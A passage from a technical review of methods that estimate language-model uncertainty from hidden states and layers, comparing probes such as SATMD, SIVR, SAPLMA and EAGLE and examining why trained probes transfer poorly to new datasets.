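2. For every answer in the other half, compute D for each token at each layer and average over the tokens. This leaves one number per layer.
3. Reduce these numbers to ten with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and fit a linear regression that predicts correctness.
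4. Compute μ and Σ again from all the training answers.

The split matters because answers used to estimate μ and Σ tend to lie closer to the centre than new ones do. Averaging the tokens' hidden states before computing D can hide how far each token lies from the centre. For example, if two tokens lie at +3 and −3 on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, each has a D of 9, but their average lies at 0 and has a D of 0. Earlier methods averaged the hidden states first and did no better than chance in most of Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests. Using only correct answers to estimate μ and Σ raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets.

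A token can lie far from the correct answers just because it is an unusual word. The relative version, SATRMD, tries to correct for this by subtracting a second distance, which measures how far the token lies from the model's answers to a broad background set of prompts. For example, a rare name with a distance of 16 from correct answers and 15 from the background would have a relative distance of only 1, while a token with distances of 16 and 4 would have a relative distance of 12.

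Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their methods on eleven datasets. On MedQUAD, whose medical answers are long, SATRMD on its own reached a PRR of 0.56 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.49 for SAPLMA and 0.36 for MSP. On TriviaQA's short answers it reached only 0.39, well behind SAPLMA at 0.52 and MSP at 0.69. Its AUROC for finding false claims in long answers from Mistral 7B was 0.65, compared with 0.62 for the probability the model gave to the claim and 0.49, which is chance level, for SAPLMA. The strongest versions overall also include MSP, so we can't tell from their results how much the distances contribute.

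Distances may still depend on an answer's subject. Researchers also use the Mahalanobis distance to detect inputs that differ from a model's training data, so a correct answer on a new subject could lie far from the training answers. SATRMD reduces this problem only if the background set contains similar material.

### Comparing one layer with another

The model builds up each prediction over many layers, and how the prediction changes along the way might indicate how reliable it is. A prediction that settles on *Canberra* by layer 16 may be more reliable than one that switches from *Sydney* to *Canberra* at layer 31, even if both end with the same probability.

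One way to follow this process is to compute what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. *LLM Factoscope* (Jinwen He and colleagues, 2023) does this by applying the matrix that produces token probabilities to the vectors at every layer, not just the last. While the model is choosing *Canberra*, that token might have a probability of 0.02 after layer 16, 0.30 after layer 24 and 0.70 after layer 32. Srey and colleagues include a version of this feature among their 19 inputs. They take the ten highest probabilities at each layer and average them over the answer's tokens. The probe gets 320 numbers that show how concentrated the probabilities were at each layer, but not which tokens they belonged to.

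The original Factoscope uses much more than this. It includes one over the chosen token's rank at each layer, so if *Canberra* moved from 20th to 2nd to 1st place, the feature would go from 0.05 to 0.5 to 1. It also measures how similar the leading candidates are between neighbouring layers, so a switch from *Sydney* to *Canberra* counts as a smaller change than a switch from *the* to *Canberra*. It also includes the model's hidden activations, so it doesn't remove information about the subject.

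In Factoscope, He and colleagues built their training data from tables of facts on Kaggle, a site that hosts public datasets. One prompt asks the model to complete a sentence with the name of the director of the film *The Beekeeper*. When the model continues with "a man who has been in the film industry for a long time", Factoscope flags the answer as non-factual. The continuation may well be true, but it doesn't give the name, so the non-factual label covers evasive answers as well as false ones.

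Other teams have had mixed results with the full set of features. In Shelmanov and colleagues' tests with a common transformer, Factoscope's features scored 0.588 and hidden states alone scored 0.582, so the additions made almost no difference. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' main comparison, Factoscope had the worst average rank of 14 methods, although it came second on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Both teams tested the features together, so their results don't show whether the layer-by-layer probabilities would do better without the hidden activations.

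A second approach measures how much a token's hidden states differ across layers. An earlier method, Chain-of-Embeddings, assumed that correct answers involve larger steps from layer to layer and smaller changes of direction. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this pattern doesn't hold for every model. On TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one version of Chain-of-Embeddings had an AUROC of 0.38, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. The paper's own method, SIVR (sequential internal variance representation), assumes only that the amount of spread is informative, and trains a probe to learn how it relates to correctness.

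SIVR describes each token with three numbers. The first is circular variance, which measures how much the direction of the hidden state varies across layers:

circular variance = 1 − length of the average of the layers' unit vectors

A unit vector keeps a vector's direction but has a length of one. With only two layers, the circular variance would be 0 if their vectors pointed the same way, 0.29 if they were at right angles and 1 if they were opposite. If a new subject rotated the vectors at every layer in the same way, the circular variance would stay the same, but the score from a linear probe on the hidden state could change a great deal. Real changes of subject are unlikely to be so uniform, but the example shows that this kind of feature is unaffected by a rotation shared by all layers.

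The next number is generalised variance, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors. It is the logarithm of the determinant of the states' covariance matrix:

generalised variance = ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + …

Each λ is the variance along one independent direction. For variances of 4 and 1, the natural logarithms sum to 1.39, and for variances of 4 and 0.25, they sum to 0. Since 33 states can vary in at most 32 independent directions, most of the 4,096 variances are zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers add a small constant to each variance. The third number is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens.

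A small transformer then reads these numbers in order, so it can detect a sudden change at one token. In the sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the generalised variance stabilises after the opening words, then jumps at the erroneous word, *Portugal*. An average over the whole sentence would mostly hide this jump. The full version of SIVR adds ten principal components of the hidden state to each token's three numbers.

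Averaged over three models and twelve datasets, SIVR had an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.764 for the best existing method. When Srey and colleagues removed parts of the input for one of the models, Ministral-8B, the three numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.763, slightly higher than the 0.755 from the complete hidden states. Removing entropy from the three lowered the AUROC to 0.713, so a good part of the performance came from the output probabilities rather than the spread across layers.

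When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, the AUROC fell on average by 0.22 for hidden states, to 0.49, and by 0.12 for the three numbers, to 0.61. The three numbers also beat lookback ratios by about 0.05. But average token entropy, one of the quantities they are built from, needs no training and scores 0.64 by itself on the same seven datasets with the same model.

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes a third approach, which uses the updates instead of the states. It adds up the feed-forward network's updates one layer at a time. The running totals form a path, and the paper's features describe its shape.

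A small example shows why the path might matter. Suppose one model makes two updates of (1.5, 2), and another makes updates of (3, 0) and then (0, 4). Both end at (3, 4), so a probe that reads only the endpoint can't distinguish them. The first path is straight, with a length of 5 and a cosine of 1 between its updates. The second turns a right angle, with a length of 7 and a cosine of 0. Doubling all the updates would double both lengths but leave the cosines and the ratio between the lengths unchanged. The paper uses only features that, like these, don't depend on scale.

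The paper defines eleven features for each layer, including the relative size of the update, the cosine with the preceding update and the curvature of the path. Two are always equal to each other, so only ten are distinct. A linear probe combines them with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability in the model's output. The probe's training penalty sets many of the weights to zero, which makes it easier to see which layers matter. A large weight might show that errors tend to occur when a particular layer's update points against the running total.

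The tests use structured output and measure how well the probe decides when to withhold an answer. They report AURC, the area under the curve of the error rate against the share of questions answered, so lower is better. The probe lowered AURC by up to 21 points compared with the maximum softmax probability, with the largest gains where that probability was most poorly calibrated. This comparison shows that the path contains information about errors that the maximum softmax probability lacks, but not whether it contains more than a hidden state does.

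### Input size

The table gives the size of each input for a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The last column is that size divided by 800, the number of training answers for most datasets in Srey and colleagues' comparison of 19 inputs. Every input except the single hidden state is an average over the answer's tokens.

| Input | Calculation | Size | Numbers per training answer |
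|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states from all layers | 33 × 4,096 | 135,168 | 169 |
| One hidden state | 4,096 | 4,096 | 5.1 |
| Attention to two preceding tokens | 32 × 32 × 2 | 2,048 | 2.6 |
| Lookback ratios | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1.3 |
| Trajectory features | 32 × 11 | 352 | 0.44 |
| Ten highest probabilities at each layer | 32 × 10 | 320 | 0.40 |
| SATMD, before PCA | 33 × 1 | 33 | 0.04 |
| SIVR's three numbers | 3 | 3 | 0.004 |

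A linear probe with fewer weights than training answers usually can't fit the labels perfectly, so it has to rely on patterns that hold for many answers. All the designed features have fewer dimensions than a hidden state, and the smallest has more than a thousand times fewer.

However, the size of the input doesn't always reflect how much a method learns from its training data. SATMD gives the probe only 33 numbers, but computing them requires a covariance matrix for every layer, each with about 8.4 million distinct entries. These entries are estimated from the correct training answers and depend on the subjects of those answers. The lookback ratio and circular variance, by contrast, are fixed formulas, so computing them requires no training data.

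A small input doesn't guarantee good transfer either. In the SIVR experiments, hidden states reduced to ten principal components per token fell to chance level on new datasets, while three numbers describing spread and entropy did not, so the content of the input must matter as well as its size. Srey and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of hidden states partly to their large number of dimensions, but the averages they report match this reduced version. Much of the variation in those ten components probably comes from the subject and format of the text.

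## The case that probes mostly learn their training data

Designing a better input for a probe helps only if the model contains some general sign of error for the probe to detect. Sceptics doubt that today's probes detect one. They think a probe trained on trivia questions, for example, mostly learns what mistakes look like in trivia questions.

### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested SAPLMA on negated sentences. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta with 60 layers. Accuracy on held-out topics was good, as in the original experiment. They then negated statements from two of the topics, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which takes the same knowledge to judge.

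The table shows the range of accuracy over the three layers. About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 0.50.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.57–0.63 |

The probes did worse than guessing on the negated facts. An accuracy of 0.37 means that reversing every verdict would give 0.63, so the probes had detected something, but it was inversely correlated with truth on these statements. For example, a probe that detects whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would score well on the original statements and misclassify their negations.

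For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from the other topic. The probes then did slightly better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

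A later experiment suggests that this failure isn't inevitable. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were nearly perfect on the first kind but had an AUROC close to 0 on the second, so they scored the false statement above the true one in almost every true-false pair. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds.

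Poulis and colleagues think that probes on the early layers mostly capture surface features, such as whether a sentence contains a "not", because the model has not yet computed whether the statement is true. This can't fully explain the earlier result, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers near the end of their model. The two experiments also differ in model, type of probe and variety of statements. Poulis and colleagues also found that their probes were reliable mainly for recalled facts and transferred much less well to statements that required several steps of counting or arithmetic.

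### What labels can't separate

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue, without relying on negation, that a probe could learn any property that matches its training labels, rather than truth. If every true statement in the training set is also widely believed, the labels fit "true and widely believed" as well as they fit "true". Other candidates include "true and easy to check online" and "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier trained on cows only on grass and camels only on sand, which later mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel.

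More varied training data would rule out some of these properties, but researchers can label only statements whose truth they already know. A probe is most useful for statements whose truth they don't know, and "true" and "widely believed" are most likely to differ for those statements.

Probes trained without truth labels have the same problem. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. The training rewards probabilities that add up to one and lie far from 0.5, without using labels for which statement is true. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on their own pairs, accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.57. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so the probe had met both requirements by detecting the word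 "not".

They also argue that a probe can extract accurate probabilities from a model that doesn't itself use them, in which case the probabilities aren't the model's beliefs. Similarly, if someone's uncle is always wrong about share prices, reversing his advice gives accurate forecasts, but they aren't what the uncle believes. A follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

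Someone building an uncertainty probe to flag errors can ignore most of this second argument, because they need accurate scores whether or not those scores match anything the model believes. But the scores may become inaccurate if the relationship the probe learned doesn't hold in new data.

### How ProbeDrift tests transfer

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe, SAPLMA and CCS, on ready-made true and false statements. Stacey and colleagues examined how far the problem extends to other probes and to answers a model writes itself. Their evaluation framework, ProbeDrift, uses two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, and six test datasets. SciQ (science exam questions), TriviaQA and CoQA have short answers, averaging about two words. PubMedQA (questions about medical research) and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, have longer ones, averaging 37.5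 words.

For each test dataset, the researchers train every method in five settings, always with 1,800 examples.

| Setting | To test on questions | To test on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | the same dataset | the same dataset |
| Near shift | 200 from each of the nine other datasets | 200 from each of the nine other datasets |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD (medical questions) | SAMSum (summaries of chats) |
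| Far shift, several datasets | 600 from each of three summary datasets | 300 from each of six question datasets |
| Far shift, one dataset | SAMSum | MedQUAD |

The correctness label is AlignScore, a smaller language model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well an answer agrees with the reference. The next table gives the PRR of the main methods for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three short-answer datasets. HUQ-SATMD combines SATMD's distances with MSP.

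| Method | In-distribution | Near shift | One dataset, same task | Far shift, several | Far shift, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| UHead | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
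| MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

SAPLMA, the oldest and simplest pure probe, is the best of them in every shifted setting. Its PRR still falls from 0.63 to 0.46 at near shift, and to 0.35 when its training data come from several datasets of another task. A PRR of 0.35 is well above chance, so the probe has learned something general, but MSP scores 0.57 without any training.

On short answers, HUQ-SATMD is the only method that beats MSP under any shift, and it does so only at near shift with one of the two models. It leads by only 0.02 there, and with Gemma-2-9B it scores 0.59 to MSP's 0.64. HUQ-SATMD also includes MSP, so its result isn't evidence that a probe alone can transfer.

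Even when the test data come from the training distribution, training a probe helps little on short answers. SAPLMA beats MSP by 0.06 on Llama, and on Gemma it scores 0.58, below MSP.

The settings don't form a steady scale of difficulty. SAPLMA did worse after training on MedQUAD alone than after training on three sets of summaries, although MedQUAD, like TriviaQA, consists of questions and answers. MedQUAD's answers are long, so it may be less like TriviaQA than the shared task suggests. The variety of the training data may matter too.

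On long answers, the probes have a clearer advantage when there is no shift. SAPLMA scores 0.32 in-distribution for Llama, while MSP is at chance with −0.01. At near shift, SAPLMA falls to 0.03, and no method in the comparison scores above 0.12 in any shifted setting. Beating MSP means little here, because MSP can't separate good long answers from bad ones. These figures depend heavily on the use of AlignScore, and the results are less bleak with labels from a language-model judge.

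Stacey and colleagues trained each probe in the main comparison once. To check how much the starting weights matter, they trained SAPLMA five times on three of the datasets. The average PRR at far shift was 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the run in the main comparison scored 0.30. That run was also 0.05 above average at near shift, so the main comparison may slightly overstate SAPLMA's performance. More training data didn't reliably help. The far-shift score fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with twice as many examples, but was 0.32 with four times as many.

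### Does the signal disappear or change direction?

A probe could fail on a new dataset because the hidden states there contain no information about correctness. Alternatively, the information could be present but in a different direction from the one the probe learned. A small example shows the difference. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers:

- In dataset A, correct answers lie at (1, 0) and incorrect ones at (−1, 0).
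- In dataset B, correct answers lie at (0, 1) and incorrect ones at (0, −1).

A linear probe trained on dataset A learns the weights (1, 0). It is perfect on A but gives every answer in dataset B a score of 0. A probe trained on B would be perfect on B, so the information is present in B. Training on both datasets could give the weights (1, 1), which work for both.

To see which explanation fits real hidden states, Stacey and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS), which finds weighted sums of the inputs that vary together with a target. They used it to predict AlignScore from the 4,096 numbers in Llama's layer-16 states, keeping only two weighted sums. This acts like a very restricted linear probe and lets them plot each answer in two dimensions. When they fit PLS on the test dataset's own training examples, better and worse answers partly separate. The answers overlap more when they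 fit it on the near-shift mix, and the separation mostly disappears at far shift.

The rank correlations between predicted and actual AlignScore on test answers decline in the same way. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rank the answers perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Test dataset | In-distribution | Near shift | Far shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
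| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Linear probes work on each of these datasets when trained on it, so the hidden states still contain information about correctness. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between hidden states and correctness differs between datasets.

The PubMedQA figures also suggest that the near-shift model may have learned a shortcut. It reached a correlation of 0.62 on its training examples, compared with 0.38 for the model fitted to PubMedQA alone, yet it failed completely on the PubMedQA test answers. The near-shift mix contains nine datasets, and a model could predict much of the variation in AlignScore just by recognising which dataset an answer came from, which wouldn't help on a new dataset. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

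In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on each of seven datasets, mostly using the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They compared the probes' directions by computing the cosine between each pair of weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Most cosines were below 0.5. The cosine was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, and probes transferred well between them. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer success was 0.59.

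"Orthogonal" is a strong word for some of these values. In this model's 3,584-dimensional hidden-state space, two random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a considerable resemblance. Even a low cosine isn't conclusive, since many different weights can fit the same training answers.

Azizian and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They took the probes trained on six datasets and used the seventh dataset's labels to find the combination of the probes' weight vectors that best fitted that dataset. This combination still did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh dataset, so part of the direction needed for the seventh was missing from the other six probes.

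A single probe trained on all seven datasets performed only slightly worse than the seven separate probes, as in the example with A and B. One probe can therefore cover many tasks if its training data include all of them. Leaving out the target task reduced performance substantially, however varied the rest of the data.

### Claims of successful transfer

Several recent papers report that their methods do transfer. Shelmanov and colleagues trained UHead on biographies and found that it beat other methods on seven other subjects. Vazhentsev and colleagues reported good results for their distance-based methods on datasets left out of the training mix. Stacey and colleagues don't dispute these results but argue that such tests mostly resemble near shift, where transfer is easiest.

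ProbeDrift doesn't replicate these methods exactly. UHead was designed to score individual claims, but ProbeDrift uses it to produce one score for a whole answer. UHead's near-shift PRR of 0.17 shows that the design doesn't transfer well in this form, but it doesn't show that UHead fails at scoring individual claims.

The same caution applies to a probe that Oscar Obeso and colleagues released in 2025 to detect invented names and other entities in long answers. They trained it on 10,000 examples with detailed labels and also adjusted the language model itself. In ProbeDrift, it had an average PRR of 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones, no better than SAPLMA at near shift. Stacey and colleagues had to treat each complete answer as a single entity, which the probe was not built for.

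The evidence that probes transfer to new data is more favourable for computer code. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), probes trained on one set of programming problems performed well above chance on another, and occasionally did better there than on problems like those in their training data. The best results still required training on the target benchmark. However, the task was the same in both sets, and performing above chance is easier than beating MSP.

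Azizian and colleagues' results help reconcile these claims with the failures. Probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions, but not between those sets and biology or mathematics. Whether a paper reports good transfer may therefore depend largely on its choice of datasets.

### Combining a probe with MSP

If a probe is better on familiar short answers and MSP is better on unfamiliar ones, a system could use both. Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed two ways to combine them. SATMD-MSP gives MSP to the probe as an extra input, and training sets the weight on MSP. HUQ-SATMD uses MSP alone for answers close to the training data and a mixture of MSP and SATMD for answers further away.

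SATMD-MSP and HUQ-SATMD both do much worse than MSP at far shift, with PRRs of 0.24 and 0.22 for Llama on short answers when the training data comes from several datasets. SATMD-MSP learned its weights from summaries, where MSP is close to chance, so it probably learned to give MSP little weight. HUQ-SATMD probably does worse because it uses the probe on unfamiliar answers, where the probe is least reliable.

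Stacey and colleagues' alternative, Hybrid Back-Off (HBO), does the opposite and reduces the probe's weight as answers become less familiar. It combines SAPLMA with MSP in four steps:

1. Measure the new answer's Mahalanobis distance from the training data.
2. Rank this distance among the N training distances, with 1 for the smallest, and divide the rank by N + 1. Call the result R.
3. Give MSP a weight of R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The probe gets the remainder.
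4. Replace each method's uncertainty score with its relative position in the test set, from 0 to 1, and take the weighted average.

Suppose there are 1,800 training answers, and the probe puts a new answer at 0.80 on this uncertainty scale while MSP puts it at 0.30. If the answer's distance ranks 180th, R is 180 ÷ 1,801, or about 0.10. MSP gets a weight of 0.60 and the probe 0.40:

0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.50

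If the distance ranks 1,620th instead, R is about 0.90, so MSP gets all the weight and the combined uncertainty is 0.30.

The rule gives the probe little weight even on familiar data. The probe gets at most half the total weight, and none when an answer is further away than about half of the training answers. If new answers had the same distribution of distances as the training answers, the probe's average weight would be 0.125.

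The next table compares HBO with its two ingredients on short answers.

| Model and method | In-distribution | Near shift | Other three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SAPLMA | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| Llama, MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama, HBO | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, SAPLMA | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Gemma, MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, HBO | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

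HBO beats both the probe and MSP in-distribution, so the probe does add something to MSP there. In the last three settings, HBO matches MSP because it barely uses the probe. At near shift, HBO scores 0.04 above MSP for Llama and 0.03 below it for Gemma. The lead for Llama falls to 0.02 without SciQ, which Stacey and colleagues had used to choose between two versions of the rule.

HBO also ranks each answer against the rest of the test set, so it can't score answers one at a time as they arrive. A working system would need a stored set of earlier scores for comparison.

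HBO backs off to MSP, which is no better than chance on long answers. HBO's in-distribution PRR on these answers is 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, while SAPLMA alone scores 0.32 for both. Under shift, HBO never exceeds 0.03. A different untrained score wouldn't have helped much, because the best of the eight others that Stacey and colleagues tried averaged only 0.10 on Llama's long answers and 0.07 on Gemma's.

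## Which layer to read

The layer a probe reads can matter more than the design of the probe. SAPLMA's lead over other probes on unfamiliar short answers depends on reading the middle layer. With Llama-3.1-8B, Stacey and colleagues measured an in-distribution PRR of 0.63 for the middle layer and 0.54 for the last. When the training data came from several datasets of another task, PRR fell to 0.35 for the middle layer and −0.14 for the last.

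Researchers have argued for three answers to the question of where to read:

- **The last layer.** By this point the model has finished its computation, and it derives the token probabilities from this state. If evidence that an answer is wrong emerges only late in the computation, earlier layers won't contain it.
- **A middle layer.** The last hidden state is specialised for predicting the next token. After *Canberra*, for example, it mainly has to make a full stop likely. Information about whether Canberra is the right city may be easier to read before this specialisation. Very early layers have a different problem, because the model has not yet worked out much about the statement.
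- **Several layers.** The best layer varies between models and datasets. In Azaria and Mitchell's experiments with SAPLMA, it moved from 20 to 28 when the same model's own sentences replaced the prepared statements. A method that reads many layers doesn't depend on one choice, and some features, such as the spread of hidden states across layers, require more than one.

### ProbeDrift's comparison of layers

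Stacey and colleagues trained SAPLMA on at least eight layers of each of six models, using hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens. The table gives the mean PRR across the six models and three datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA). In a model with 32 layers, "middle + 4" is layer 20.

| Layer | In-distribution | Near shift | Far shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle − 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
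| Middle − 8 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Middle − 4 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Middle + 4 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Middle + 8 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Middle + 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Probes on the early layers do worse in every setting, which fits the idea that the model has not yet computed much that bears on correctness. In-distribution, a probe on the last layer scores only 0.04 below one on the middle layer, but at far shift it keeps about a tenth of its in-distribution score, compared with a third for the middle layer. The last layer therefore still contains information about correctness, but what a probe learns from it transfers less well. This could be because the last layer is specialised for predicting the next token, and the words in a two-word trivia answer are very different from those in a news summary, though the experiment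 doesn't test that explanation.

The middle layer also beats the last at far shift by 0.11 when correctness is measured by word overlap (ROUGE-L) and by 0.12 when it is measured by exact match.

The averages hide some variation between models:

| Model | Near shift, middle | Near shift, last | Far shift, middle | Far shift, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
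| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | about 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Qwen-2.5-3B is the exception. Its last layer beats its middle layer under both kinds of shift, but its best layer is eight layers after the middle, where the probe scores 0.34 at near shift and 0.20 at far shift. This is a reason not to always use the exact middle layer, but it doesn't support using the last layer instead. Although Qwen is the smallest of the six models, one exception isn't enough to tell whether size, training or something else is responsible.

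Changing the layer doesn't solve the problem of long answers. On PubMedQA, averaged over Llama and Gemma, all eight layers had a negative PRR at near shift with AlignScore. At far shift, one layer reached 0.29, but the other seven scored between −0.02 and 0.07, so the high score may well be a fluke.

### Which gaps are too small to trust

Most of these figures come from a single training run. Stacey and colleagues' five repeated runs show how much the starting weights affect the result at each layer. The table covers Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, with standard deviations in brackets.

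| Layer and runs | In-distribution | Near shift | Far shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, single run | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Middle, mean of five | 0.62 (0.03) | 0.51 (0.07) | 0.29 (0.10) |
| Last, single run | 0.61 | 0.24 | −0.33 |
| Last, mean of five | 0.57 (0.03) | 0.08 (0.12) | −0.02 (0.18) |

In the single run, the last layer appears to rank answers backwards at far shift, but its average over five runs is close to chance. In the comparison of models above, replacing −0.33 with −0.02 would raise Llama's three-dataset average for the last layer from −0.10 to about 0. The middle layer averages 0.22 over five runs, so Llama's gap at far shift shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.22, which is still large.

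The repeated runs also give a rough threshold for other comparisons. Averaged over the three datasets, the middle layer's PRR had a standard deviation of 0.01 in-distribution, 0.03 at near shift and 0.05 at far shift. If two layers are equally noisy, their difference has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.07 at far shift. A far-shift gap below about 0.14 (two standard deviations) in a single model could easily come from the starting weights. The gaps between the middle and last layers for Falcon, Qwen and the instruction-tuned Llama are all smaller than this.

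Averaging over six models reduces the noise. If the noise is independent between models, the threshold at far shift drops to about 0.06. The average gap of 0.15 between the middle and last layers is well above this threshold, but the gap of 0.03 between the middle layer and the one eight layers later is below it. The results support reading somewhere between the middle layer and about eight layers later, but don't show which layer in that range is best.

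These thresholds are probably too low. The last layer was noisier than the middle one on SciQ, and a different sample of training questions would add variation that repeated runs on the same questions don't measure. However, the difference between layers remained with four times as many training examples, with Llama's middle layer scoring 0.32 at far shift and its last layer scoring 0.09.

### Averaging confidence over several layers

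A system can also use several layers without training a probe. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, ask the model to rate its own answer and read the rating from more than one layer. Their method, EAGLE, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A new prompt shows it the question and the answer, and asks for a rating from 0 (very likely incorrect) to 9 (very likely correct).
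3. At the position where the model is about to produce the rating, EAGLE takes the hidden states from the last few layers. It multiplies each by the model's output matrix, as Factoscope does, to get scores for the next token.
4. It averages these scores over the layers and converts the scores for the ten digits into probabilities that add up to one.
5. The confidence is the average rating under these probabilities, not the most probable rating.

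Suppose only the ratings 5 and 9 have appreciable probability. The last layer gives them scores of 0 and 4, while an earlier layer gives both 0. Using the last layer alone, the probability of 9 is 0.98 and the average rating is 8.9. Averaging the two layers' scores gives 0 and 2, which lowers the probability of 9 to 0.88 and the average rating to 8.5. The most probable rating is 9 in both cases.

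Xiao and colleagues tested EAGLE on trivia, school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The next table gives averages over the three datasets for EAGLE and for the best of four other methods on each measure. Those methods work by comparing repeated answers, asking the model whether its answer is true, or using a weighted sequence probability.

| Model | ECE, EAGLE | ECE, best other | AUROC, EAGLE | AUROC, best other |
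|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 0.032 | 0.126 | 0.616 | 0.605 |
| Llama3 70B | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.140 | 0.198 | 0.705 | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.062 | 0.124 | 0.648 | 0.578 |

EAGLE greatly improves calibration but improves ranking less, and an AUROC of 0.62 is not much better than chance. None of the other methods is a trained probe, so the comparison doesn't show whether EAGLE could replace one.

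Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out what the extra layers contribute. For Llama3 8B on TriviaQA, adding the other layers reduced the ECE of the average rating from 0.188 with the last layer alone to 0.017. Adding layers did not improve the ECE of the most probable rating, which was 0.279 with the last layer alone and 0.283 with several.

This pattern suggests that much of the benefit may come from making overconfident ratings less extreme, as in the example above. Such a correction can greatly improve calibration while barely changing the order of the answers. The comparison with and without extra layers uses only ECE, so it doesn't establish that those layers help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

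On the mathematics questions, EAGLE worked best with the last few layers, by both ECE and AUROC. This seems to conflict with ProbeDrift, possibly because EAGLE and SAPLMA use the layers differently. EAGLE applies the model's output matrix, which was trained on the last layer's states, so it may give misleading results on a middle layer. SAPLMA learns new weights for whichever layer it uses.

### Predicting each layer from the one before

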